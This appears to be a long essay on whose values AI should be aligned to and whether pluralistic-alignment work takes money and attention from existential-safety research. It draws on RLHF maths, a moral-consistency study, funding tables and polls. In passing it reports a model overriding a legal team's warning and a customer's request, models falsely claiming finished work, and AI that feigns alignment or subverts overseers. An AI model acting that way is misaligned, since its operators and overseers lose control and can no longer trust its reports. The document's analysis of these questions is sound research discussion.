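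Rohin Shah agreed that a safe AI would need some knowledge of human values, but denied that developers had to build in all of them. Even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, contained a great deal of information about what people want. In a difficult case, an AI could explain the options and ask its user which one they preferred, as a well-motivated personal assistant would.

Another commenter asked what the assistant should do if its employer received a new moral argument from a friend whom a hostile AI might have manipulated. Shah thought it should explain the risk and let the employer decide. The commenter replied that the assistant would first need to distinguish honest philosophy from skilled manipulation, and asked how anyone would train it to do so. Shah hoped AI would be able to recognise manipulation or offer equally persuasive counterarguments.

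*What is it to solve the alignment problem* also narrows the task by counting the problem as solved if people keep superintelligences under control and get the work they want from them, even if the systems never share human values. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly argues that an AI's motives need only produce safe behaviour whenever it has a real chance to go rogue. It concedes that some worries remain, such as an AI that pretends to be aligned.

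These replies weaken Armstrong's conclusion. An AI may need to understand that people care more about staying alive than about distant changes in orbits, but it does not need a complete moral theory. Shah's assistant can postpone many other questions by asking its employer. But if it serves two people who disagree, it has to know whom to ask and whose answer counts, which are questions about the alignment target. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that most technical discussion has concerned one person and one AI, where these questions do not come up.

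### How training a chatbot installs values

Language models offer a practical test of the simple thesis, because developers already train them to behave reliably. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate model learns to give each answer a single score, r. A common method fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

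P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Suppose A is more accurate and B is more respectful of religion. A rater who chooses A may care a lot about accuracy or very little about religion, and the single score does not show which. When developers train the chatbot to earn higher scores, the same adjustment can make it more accurate and less respectful of religion.

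Pooling the ratings involves another choice. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites a result that when raters differ in ways the training does not record, the method in effect applies a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives. In an invented example where each pair appears equally often, 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A.

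| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B ranks first even though 60% of raters like A best. If the engineers had left out answer C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%. In this example, the seemingly technical choice of which answers to compare determines whether the majority gets its way.

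A written specification makes the choice of values easier to see. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revises its own answers to fit a list of written principles, and a model then judges which of two answers fits them better. Another developer could use a different list and keep the rest of the procedure. This is the best evidence for the simple thesis, since it shows that people can study and improve a training method without agreeing on the principles.

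But testing the method requires some principles. Libert and colleagues describe "helpful, honest and harmless" as the standard that developers have widely adopted. To measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, someone has to decide which requests are harmful. Reasonable people disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to obtain an abortion where it is illegal. If the test counts an explanation as a failure, engineers who improve the model's score also teach it to take one side of that dispute.

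Developers also choose the raters, even when they leave recruitment to a contractor. Two companies could use the same questions, instructions and software and still produce different models because their raters had different moral views. Gabriel asked whether an AI should learn from everyone's behaviour or leave out sociopaths and fundamentalists. Data cannot settle that question, because how people behave does not show how they should behave.

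The method is therefore easier to separate from values than any model trained with it. LaCroix similarly considers his three axes of misalignment separable in analysis but not independent in real deployments. Researchers can reasonably compare training methods while leaving the final values open, but a company can't release a chatbot without giving it values.

In a forum discussion of alignment targets, one participant said he had assumed the technical problem could be separated from the choice of values until he saw how developers actually align language models. His critic expected developers of more advanced AI to aim mainly for obedience to instructions, because people can correct an obedient system if it goes wrong. This would postpone many moral questions, and it may well be safer than fixing a full set of values at the start. But whoever issues the instructions would then answer those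 questions, and the developer would still have to decide who that is.

### Consistency before content

Libert and colleagues offer a different reason to do some technical work first. They argue that a system can't follow any set of values unless it behaves consistently. Its decisions should stay the same when someone merely rewords a situation, and change sensibly when the moral stakes change. They call this moral competence and think researchers can test it without choosing a moral theory.

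The researchers tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an AI monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review. In another, an AI in technical support must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost. In the third, a financial company's AI can either answer a customer's question about data policy or send a link to the policy. The researchers wrote each situation in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They also ran versions in which extra information made one option clearly right.

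They scored each model on four properties, with 1 as the best possible score on each. Stability (S) means giving the same decision across wordings, and monotonicity (M) means not switching back and forth as the stakes rise. Decisiveness (D) means not choosing almost at random. Pareto viability (P) means picking the option that everyone involved prefers and the relevant authorities allow. The first three scores can't fall below 0, but P falls to −1 if a model always picks the wrong option. The overall score is

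C = (S × M × D × P)^¼

with a negative P counted as zero. A model that fails completely on one property therefore scores zero overall.

No model did well throughout. Rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by as much as 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one job. Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on the chemical leak but 0.36 on the data-policy question. Libert and colleagues suggest that systems like these cannot yet be aligned with anything. That claim is too strong, because some models behaved very consistently in particular jobs. The tests also used scripted yes-or-no decisions and did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

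The data-policy results give some support to the view that the two questions can be studied separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the information almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference for sending a link 85–90% of the time. Claude scored 0.81 and Kimi scored 0.80. Models with opposite policies can therefore be about equally competent by this measure, so researchers could work on consistency without deciding which policy is better.

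However, the measure still depends on value judgements. Someone has to decide which features are morally relevant to write a paraphrase that preserves them all. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that the test of Pareto viability requires judging whose preferences count and which authorities are legitimate. Claude lost most of its marks on this test, scoring 0.43. It sometimes insisted on disclosing details after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link. A model can be consistent because it is inflexible, and the researchers warn that training models to score higher might make them more rigid.

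### If people never come to agree

Postponing questions about values is more attractive if people are likely to settle them eventually. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that much of alignment research assumes that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree on one ethics. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They cite Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as an example, because it treats present disagreements as errors that an idealised process could remove.

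Leibo and colleagues reject the axiom. They point to disagreements that persist despite more education and information, and to societies that differ over whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, or rewards for effort. In their view, people live together peacefully because of courts, legislatures and habits of compromise rather than shared values. They want different communities to shape the AI systems they use, with authority spread among users, companies and regulators. They also argue that the search for one correct set of values distracts from this practical work.

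A forum critic objected that most people worried about extinction are not looking for an objective morality. They think it is hard to make an AI share human goals at all, and would settle for one that did not kill everyone. One of the paper's authors replied that people may recognise the difference and still build the assumption of agreement into their plans. Both points seem fair, since preventing extinction does not require moral convergence, but a plan to give an AI humanity's values later does require those values to be coherent enough for it to follow.

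Leibo and colleagues also argue that even the goal of preventing human extinction requires choices about values once it becomes a concrete plan. People have to decide which near-term sacrifices are acceptable, who should make them, and which parts of human life they most need to preserve. Some cultures put sacred values above survival. If countries can't agree, a safety plan may never start, and if it does start, each country will be tempted to leave the sacrifices to others. A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence would face both problems. Negotiators would have to weigh a lower risk of catastrophe against, for example, a delay in medical treatments that advanced AI might have produced.

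This is a strong argument for addressing politics now, but technical alignment is still just as necessary. Leibo and colleagues rely on institutions that can monitor and punish powerful AI systems. They want authority spread widely enough that no system can dominate, and feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them. They do not show how to build mechanisms that would work against a superintelligence. If one system could overpower every court and government, its goals would matter more than those institutions.

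Some questions about values can wait much longer than others. People can put off deciding what to do with distant galaxies, unless an early decision would lock in the answer. Whose instructions the first very capable AI systems should follow is a more urgent question, because they will take instructions from somebody as soon as their developers switch them on.

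## Whether money, researchers and lab attention come from one pool

Pluralistic alignment and existential-safety research can overlap and still compete for the same people and money. The displacement rate d is the share of new work in one field that replaces work in the other, and it depends on who funds the work and who gets hired. Nobody has measured d directly, but figures on staff, grants and computing power show where the two fields could compete and where they probably don't.

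### Researchers

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of technical work meant to stop future AI systems from doing large unintended harm, gives the most detailed count of people. It sorts the field into about 70 research agendas and estimates the staff of many of them in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two people working half-time count as one. The agenda closest to pluralistic alignment is "Aligned to who?", which covers technical ways of taking account of the plurality of human values, cultures and communities and has an estimated 5 to 15 FTEs. The table compares it with other agendas from the survey's website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety.

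| Agenda | What its researchers do | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning to context | Fit AI to the roles people play in good practices and institutions | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Derive rules for AI from models of civic deliberation | 5–10 |
| Aligned to who? | Find ways to align AI with many values and communities | 5–15 |
| Control | Get useful work from AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers | 5–50 |
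| AI scheming evaluations | Test whether models pursue hidden goals while pretending to comply | 30–60 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Use simple tools for reading a model's internals on practical safety problems | 30–60 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal signals into separate, meaningful features | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the mechanisms inside a model piece by piece | 100–200 |

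If everyone working on "Aligned to who?" had worked on reverse engineering instead, the reverse engineering agenda would have grown by between 2.5% (5 people joining 200) and 15% (15 people joining 100). If they had studied scheming, that field would have grown by more, between 8% and 50%. How much other safety work loses when a researcher chooses "Aligned to who?" therefore depends a good deal on which safety team would otherwise have hired that person.

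The estimate limits how much existential safety can have lost to this agenda, but it doesn't measure the rate, d. If all 15 people had come from safety teams that could not replace them, d would be 1 and the loss would still be only 15 people. The compilers think the whole field is growing by around 20% a year. At that pace, reverse engineering alone would gain 20 to 40 people a year, more than all of "Aligned to who?".

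The true number of people working on pluralistic alignment is almost certainly higher. According to its *Methodology*, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety covered one year, up to 30 November 2025, and used only public information. It left out policy, strategy and misuse, and kept about 700 of the more than 2,000 links first collected. People can appear under several agendas, so adding up the rows of the table would count some of them more than once.

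The largest gap in the compilers' list is university groups that study language processing. The compilers list nine outputs under "Aligned to who?", while Wu and Bodhwani found 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects. The two counts cover different periods, and Wu and Bodhwani used a broader scope, but a difference that large suggests that many of the researchers are outside the community the compilers know best. Wu and Bodhwani are an example, since both work at Amazon and note that the survey is unrelated to their jobs there.

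The review includes some of the missing work under another name. Taylor Sorensen, lead author on the 2024 roadmap, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh helped write a test of whether reward models can follow stated values. The review lists this test under steering, in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025), an entry that has no staff estimate. It also doesn't estimate how many people write companies' model specifications or train models' characters, two jobs that directly affect whose values a chatbot follows.

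Full-time equivalents also don't show how many projects people divide their time among. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists nine outputs under *Aligned to who?*. One of them, a dataset of preferences from different communities, has 15 authors, which equals the top estimate for the entire agenda. Another, on levels of democracy in AI governance, has 14. Most of these authors must have spent much of the year on other work.

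Some of the work on the same list is close to existential safety, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper about existential risk from AI slowly taking over human roles, and the sociotechnical research agenda, which the safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger helped write. Many of these people could plausibly have spent the time on existential safety, and some were arguably doing so already. A doctoral student in a language-processing group who gave up pluralism would more likely have chosen another topic in that field. The value of d may be quite high for the small group that the compilers counted, but it is probably low for the larger group they missed.

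### Funders who worry about catastrophe

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

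Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was for projects that help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. A researcher studying how to stop one company from controlling advanced AI could argue that the work qualifies, but that would be much harder for someone trying to match a chatbot's answers to the spread of opinion in Japan. Most pluralistic alignment research therefore does not compete for this money.

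The head of this grantmaking writes that staff time is the main limit on what the organisation can achieve, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If that is right, a dollar that somebody else gives to pluralism takes very little away from existential-safety work. Losing an experienced researcher from a safety team to a pluralism project may set that work back a lot, because the team will have the money for a replacement but nobody to hire. Grantmakers' time is scarce too, and a small grant to an unfamiliar group can take as long to investigate as a large grant to a familiar one.

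The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a better place to look for direct competition, because it has paid for both kinds of work in one round. It organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about extinction. In 2024 it added two tracks, for fairness and freedom, each with its own evaluators. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defends both values as moral imperatives in their own right and as an "indispensable stepping-stone" to reducing future risks to humanity.

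In the 2025 round, twelve evaluators estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant. Tallinn then chose how much weight to give each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the results by track. The table shows three groups that work on democratic input or plural values, followed by two that work on catastrophic risk. The "Average" column shows the money awarded by a simulated evaluator that weighted all twelve evaluators' opinions equally.

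| Organisation | Main | Fairness | Freedom | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $0 | $195,000 | $0 | $0 | $195,000 |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | $0 | $116,000 | $33,000 | $0 | $149,000 |
| Plurality Institute | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $318,000 | $7,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $0 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $1,607,000 |

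The three groups at the top received a total of $444,000, about 1.3% of the $34.33 million recommended in the round. None of it came from the Main evaluators. The most concrete case for displacement in the published figures is that, without the special tracks, these groups might have received nothing and Tallinn might have given the $444,000 to groups working on extinction risk.

Two details weaken it. Tallinn's total was not fixed, since SFF had expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million and ended well above that. The Fairness evaluators, including Kasirzadeh, also recommended $1.8 million, less than the $2 million to $4 million SFF had expected, so another good application on fairness might have received money without any other group losing a grant.

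Money from the special tracks did not necessarily leave existential safety either. The Freedom evaluators recommended almost $14 million, including most of MIRI's award. (Two of MIRI's leaders were Main evaluators, and a conflict of interest may explain why the Main track gave MIRI so little.) The Fairness evaluators gave more to the Centre for the Governance of AI than to any group working on democratic input. Counting all the spending labelled "fairness" and "freedom" as a loss to extinction research would therefore be a serious mistake.

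The evaluators' choices are also a kind of expert ranking, and a more demanding one than an opinion poll because money depended on them. They agree fairly well with the low rank that the character of AI systems received at the February 2026 meeting on existential security. Both groups were small and selected for their interest in existential risks. Respondents to the larger survey of 24 AI risks rated how dangerous each one was, not where another researcher would do the most good. People outside existential safety were not asked in any of the three exercises what they would give up to work on pluralism.

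*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the Future of Life Institute, SFF, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation as funders of "Aligned to who?" All four also fund other work in the review. ARIA, a British government research agency, supports both "Aligning to context" and attempts to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. These funders could well have spent the money for one kind of work on the other.

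### Public money

The British government pays for both kinds of work through one department. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, as Fortune (2025) reported, stressed that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that his department dealt with bias and discrimination elsewhere, for instance through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, while the institute focused on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime.

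The announcement may have moved very little money, although it looks like an order to replace work on fairness with work on security. Kyle and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, both said that the new name reflected priorities the staff had always had. If they were right, the announcement described an existing division of labour. Kyle gave no budget for either side, so we can't tell from his statement whether the department cut spending on fairness to pay for security. In principle it could have, since the same minister controls both budgets.

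The institute also leads The Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 that awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000 each. Its backers include Canadian and Australian government bodies, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The fund's stated aim is AI that is "safe, reliable, and beneficial to society", which is broad enough to cover some research on whose values AI serves. But its main argument for alignment research is that people may be unable to understand or control future systems, so a proposal on reflecting public opinion would have to show how it addresses that problem.

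American military research money is easier to classify. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), a paper on making a model follow a chosen set of values from a few examples, acknowledges support from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. It cites the same contract number that Sorensen and colleagues gave for their roadmap. The contract belongs to In the Moment, a DARPA programme on automated decisions where trusted human experts disagree, such as treating casualties on a battlefield. The programme's managers wanted algorithms that decide as a particular medic would. If nobody had proposed work on pluralism, they would probably have paid for another approach to the same problem.

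Civilian science agencies are a less certain case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), which examines how much latitude people and models have in judging which answer is better, had support from the US National Science Foundation, the European Research Council and Flemish public funds. The shallow review also lists the National Science Foundation as a funder of research on extracting what a model has learned even when its answers are false, which is closely tied to existential safety. An agency like this can fund either kind of work, but its reviewers choose among proposals from all of computer science. If they rejected a proposal on pluralism, the money would usually go to something unrelated to both.

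### OpenAI's two promises of 2023

OpenAI publicly committed to both kinds of work within a few weeks in 2023. In May, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten $100,000 grants from OpenAI's nonprofit arm for experiments in setting up a democratic process to decide what rules AI systems should follow. In July, the company announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling a superintelligence, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over four years.

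OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that grants went to ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. The teams had to recruit people with little internet access, turn disagreement into a usable result and make the process open enough for the public to trust. OpenAI then said it was designing a process to collect outside views and use them to train and shape its models, but it kept the power to decide what to do with those views.

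Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

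The promise was worded loosely enough that OpenAI might have kept it and still given the team much less than the fifth of its resources that many people took it to mean. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. On one reading of the promise, the team would get 20 units spread over four years, or 5 a year. If the company was using 200 units a year by the end of that period, the team's share would be 2.5%.

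Nothing suggests that the democratic-input grants took computing power from the Superalignment team. According to Leike, the team was competing with OpenAI's products for it. The grants totalled $1 million, came from OpenAI's nonprofit, and mostly paid for outside teams to consult people, which needs few specialised chips. Cancelling them would have given the Superalignment team almost no extra computing power. OpenAI also announced the team as an addition to its existing work on misuse, bias and other present risks.

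Nearly 1,000 teams applied for the million dollars offered for democratic input. A common estimate at the time put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers in the world at around 300, so the teams cannot have come mainly from that field. Most of the applicants were not working on existential safety and would not have been hired to.

### Who pays for viewpoint balance

AI companies have stronger reasons to pay for work on viewpoint balance themselves than for any other part of pluralistic alignment, because a chatbot that seems to favour one party annoys many of their customers. Although no law required it to, Google suspended Gemini's feature for generating pictures of people in February 2024, within weeks of launching it, because of the outcry over its historical images.

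In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models. Companies remained free to sell other models to everyone else, but a reputation for bias could now hurt their chances of winning federal contracts.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias that autumn. OpenAI's October test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. The company reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones. Anthropic published a comparison of six models in November. Given the timing, the order may have prompted the tests, but both companies also had commercial reasons to run them and may have started before the order was issued.

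This fits Critch's expectation that companies would develop whatever makes their products easier to sell. If that expectation is right, company engineers would spend the same hours on viewpoint balance even if the academic field did not exist, and critics should not blame pluralism researchers for that time.

The pressure covers only a small part of pluralistic alignment. An American procurement rule gives companies no reason to represent Indonesian opinion or to let users decide what a model should refuse. The order also named "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that models should avoid. A government that decides which values count as ideological is choosing part of the alignment target, so its demand for neutrality may narrow the range of views in a model's answers. Research on Overton pluralism could show when that happens, but neither the government nor its suppliers have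 much reason to fund it.

Inside the companies, the two kinds of work probably compete for some of the same people. The staff who adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training can spend a week either making its answers about abortion even-handed or stopping it from claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. The shallow review's guess is that more than 500 people across the industry do this kind of adjustment in some sense. No company has published how these staff divide their time.

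Some work belongs to both pluralistic alignment and existential-safety research and cannot be divided between them. In "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI", OpenAI (October 2026) reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. The people who write such a document decide whose intentions count and how far a model must submit to correction in the same sentences.

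### What the figures imply for the displacement rate

For money, d looks low in most cases. It is probably close to 0 for a DARPA contract and for company spending that customers or governments demand. It is likely small for a civilian science agency, because existential safety is one of hundreds of subjects that might receive the money instead. At SFF it could be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on whether Tallinn would have given the same total without the special tracks. These are judgements based on the funders' aims and budgets, since nobody has observed what they would have done otherwise.

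In hiring, the source of recruits matters more than the topic. Suppose a new institute for pluralistic alignment hires ten researchers, and d is 0.05 for each one from a university language group and 0.8 for each one from a safety team. Both rates are invented, but the gap between them reflects the shortage of experienced safety staff.

| Hired from universities | Hired from safety teams | Average d |
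|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.425 |

Someone who values existential-safety work five times as highly as pluralism work, and so breaks even at 0.2, should welcome the institute if it hires one researcher from a safety team and object if it hires three. A funder could respond to the objection without spending less on pluralism, by paying for doctoral places in university groups and asking the institute not to recruit from safety teams.

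The same reasoning applies in the other direction, though there is even less data. Coefficient Giving's rapid growth may be drawing researchers out of work on fairness or public participation, since it encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. A university group that studies whose values chatbots follow cannot easily match those salaries. No published count shows how many researchers have moved in either direction.

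The missing evidence would not be hard to collect. OpenAI turned down about 990 teams in 2023, and some of them must have come close to winning. A researcher could trace what those teams did next. If most carried on with public participation or went back to unrelated jobs, d for those grants would be near 0. If many moved into existential safety while the winners stayed away from it, the complaint about displacement would have its first direct support. SFF could do the same with applicants who narrowly missed funding on its Fairness track.

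## Whether concern about extinction displaces other concerns about AI

Most critics who call extinction a distraction are concerned about attention as well as money. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A *Nature* editorial the next month told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. People can care about both, however, and still give one less time than they otherwise would.

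### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues found the distraction argument mostly in opinion pieces, blogs and interviews, so they rebuilt it as premises that they could test. The opening premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
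- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

The other premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes now. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that warnings of extinction caused the investment boom or gave executives their influence. They also see little sign that companies steer discussion toward the future. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, chief executive Sundar Pichai called the results unacceptable. In 2024, whistleblowers told the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning officials about safety risks, which a company would have little reason to do if it wanted the public to think about future dangers.

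People who doubt that concern about extinction displaces other concerns point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because legislators had already spent some of their time debating and passing the catastrophic-risk bill before he vetoed it.

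Swoboda and colleagues argue that even if all four effects were real, distraction would not automatically follow, because rules for current AI may also make extinction less likely. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about present harms might prioritize removing bias and abuse from training data, while one worried about extinction might think that this does nothing to prevent it.

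Their reconstruction leaves out a simpler argument. Blake Richards and three co-authors wrote in *Noema* in 2023 that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. This can cause distraction without any executive manipulating anybody. But as with O'Sullivan's complaint about lost time, the attention need not come from other AI problems. An editor who makes room for a story about extinction might drop one about football rather than one about biased hiring software.

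### What headlines about extinction do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about immediate harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

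Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The February study asked about capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood, the chance of the problem happening within ten years, and impact, how significant it would be if it happened. They therefore asked about likelihood and impact in May, and about all three in June.

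The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
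|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the February result is statistically significant. The fall in impact in May is the best evidence for distraction, but it just misses significance, and the June study did not reproduce it. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely.

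The experiments compared reading about extinction with reading nothing, so they don't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces a story about bias. They also tested the effect of five headlines, while the critics worry about years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That claim is more cautious than the paper's title and fits the evidence better.

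A reader could stay just as worried about bias or job losses but lose interest in who writes a chatbot's rules, so the results provide very little evidence about pluralistic alignment.

### Five kinds of evidence from 2023

Swoboda and colleagues also drew on a 2023 study that Grunewald posted on a forum. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. Interest in extinction risk from AI had risen sharply that spring, and Grunewald looked for signs that other concerns about AI had suffered. The study covered policies, internet searches, social media followers, funding and the history of environmentalism.

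The main American policy of the period was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. O'Sullivan later cited the order as a sign of distraction because it placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on subjects including workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Grunewald did see some evidence of crowding out in Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. But Grunewald thought it made sense for an international meeting to concentrate on global dangers.

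Grunewald used data on internet searches to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in 14 other topics, after controlling for general interest in AI. Ten effects were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in extinction appeared to raise searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI companies, by 0.4 standard deviations, and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by 0.3. It appeared to lower searches for "copyright" by 0.3 and for "AI ethics" by 0.1.

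The small fall for "AI ethics", the topic closest to the dispute, deserves more attention than Grunewald gave it. But searches for "AI ethics" still rose by a standard deviation after extinction became big news. The estimates also assume that nothing outside the model affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. For instance, a widely watched hearing in Congress could make people look up both extinction and algorithmic bias.

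Several well-known critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction stories than before it. Funding had not collapsed. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

The comparison with environmentalism was the least certain. Grunewald wondered whether people should accuse climate change of distracting from air pollution, since air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide. People sometimes say that nobody makes this accusation. An expert on air quality said that rich countries took up climate change after controlling their air pollution, and that poor countries never forgot about pollution. Deaths from air pollution have fallen as a share of all deaths, but might have fallen faster without the attention to climate change.

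Grunewald thought that none of the five pieces of evidence was conclusive, but that together they gave some reason to doubt that concern about extinction had drawn attention or resources away from current harms. The study covered only the first months after the warnings, so it could rule out an immediate collapse in interest or funding but not a slower decline. Grunewald also came to think that the argument over distraction was drawing attention away from a more useful debate about how large each risk is.

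### Polls since 2023

Later polls show no sign of a gradual decline in public concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that worry about losing jobs to AI is growing.

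Fear of extinction grew over the same years among American liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the share with this concern as 42% of liberals in 2023 and 61% in 2026, compared with 45% and 44% of conservatives. If fear of extinction displaced other worries, liberals should have become less concerned about bias or job losses than they would otherwise have been. Nobody seems to have checked this, though pollsters could by asking the same people about both subjects every year.

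Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) bears more directly on who controls AI. In it, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents held both views. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

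The level of concern depends heavily on the question. In another survey by YouGov, 41% were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race", while 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

People can also worry about extinction without making AI a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Even among those who expected extinction, fewer than one in ten put AI in their top two. Since this fear hardly affects people's political priorities, it is unlikely to displace many other issues.

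### Worries as complements

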